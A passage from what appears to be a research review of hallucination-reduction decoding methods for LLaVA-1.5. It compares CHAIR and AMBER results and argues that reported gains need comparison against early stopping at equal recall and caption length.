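| w = 1 | 4.5% | 18.2% | 76.0% | 96 |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 78.6% | 98 |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 32.6% | 81.6% | 105 |
| w = 0 | 24.2% | 73.4% | 85.2% | 109 |

At w = 0.25, CHAIR-i was about half the greedy score. Omission cannot explain this gain, because recall was slightly higher and captions longer. Even at w = 1, CHAIR-i was less than half the early-stopping score at about the same recall.

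On AMBER, w = 0.25 lowered the hallucination rate per mention from 7.6% to 6.5% but raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 31.8% to 37.7%. The descriptions covered more of the real objects (63.8%, up from 49.3%), so each had more chances to contain an error. Reporting only the share of descriptions with a hallucination would have made the method look harmful.

The success of reward-guided decoding does not support the fading-attention explanation, though, because the method leaves LLaVA's attention unchanged. It uses two outside models to check the picture and generates 30 candidates for every sentence.

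### Which gains remain

Reward-guided decoding has the clearest gain at equal recall. Five other methods each lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-i by 2.4 to 3.0 points with recall about the same or higher: HalTrapper, MemVR, SPARC, replacing earlier sentences with a summary, and numbering image tokens by Manhattan distance. HalTrapper, MemVR and the Manhattan numbering also kept caption length nearly constant. CRoPS nearly kept recall too, but it was compared with a sampled baseline. IKOD lost a little recall, but it probably still lowered CHAIR-i more than early stopping would.

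These gains are plausible but modest, about as large as the gain from asking for a brief description. Most were also reported by the methods' own developers.

VCD has failed to reduce hallucination in comparisons at equal caption length and at equal recall. In addition to the results at fixed token limits, Lee found that recall stayed at 80.5% with VCD while CHAIR-i rose slightly, from 14.4% to 15.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

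VISTA, PTI, PAINT and SAE have some of the lowest CHAIR scores in this field, but they still need to be compared with early stopping. The comparison matters most for PTI, PAINT and SAE, which lowered recall or F1. Lee's curve covers only LLaVA-1.5, so newer models such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 would need their own curves. With greedy decoding, each curve would take just one ordinary run.
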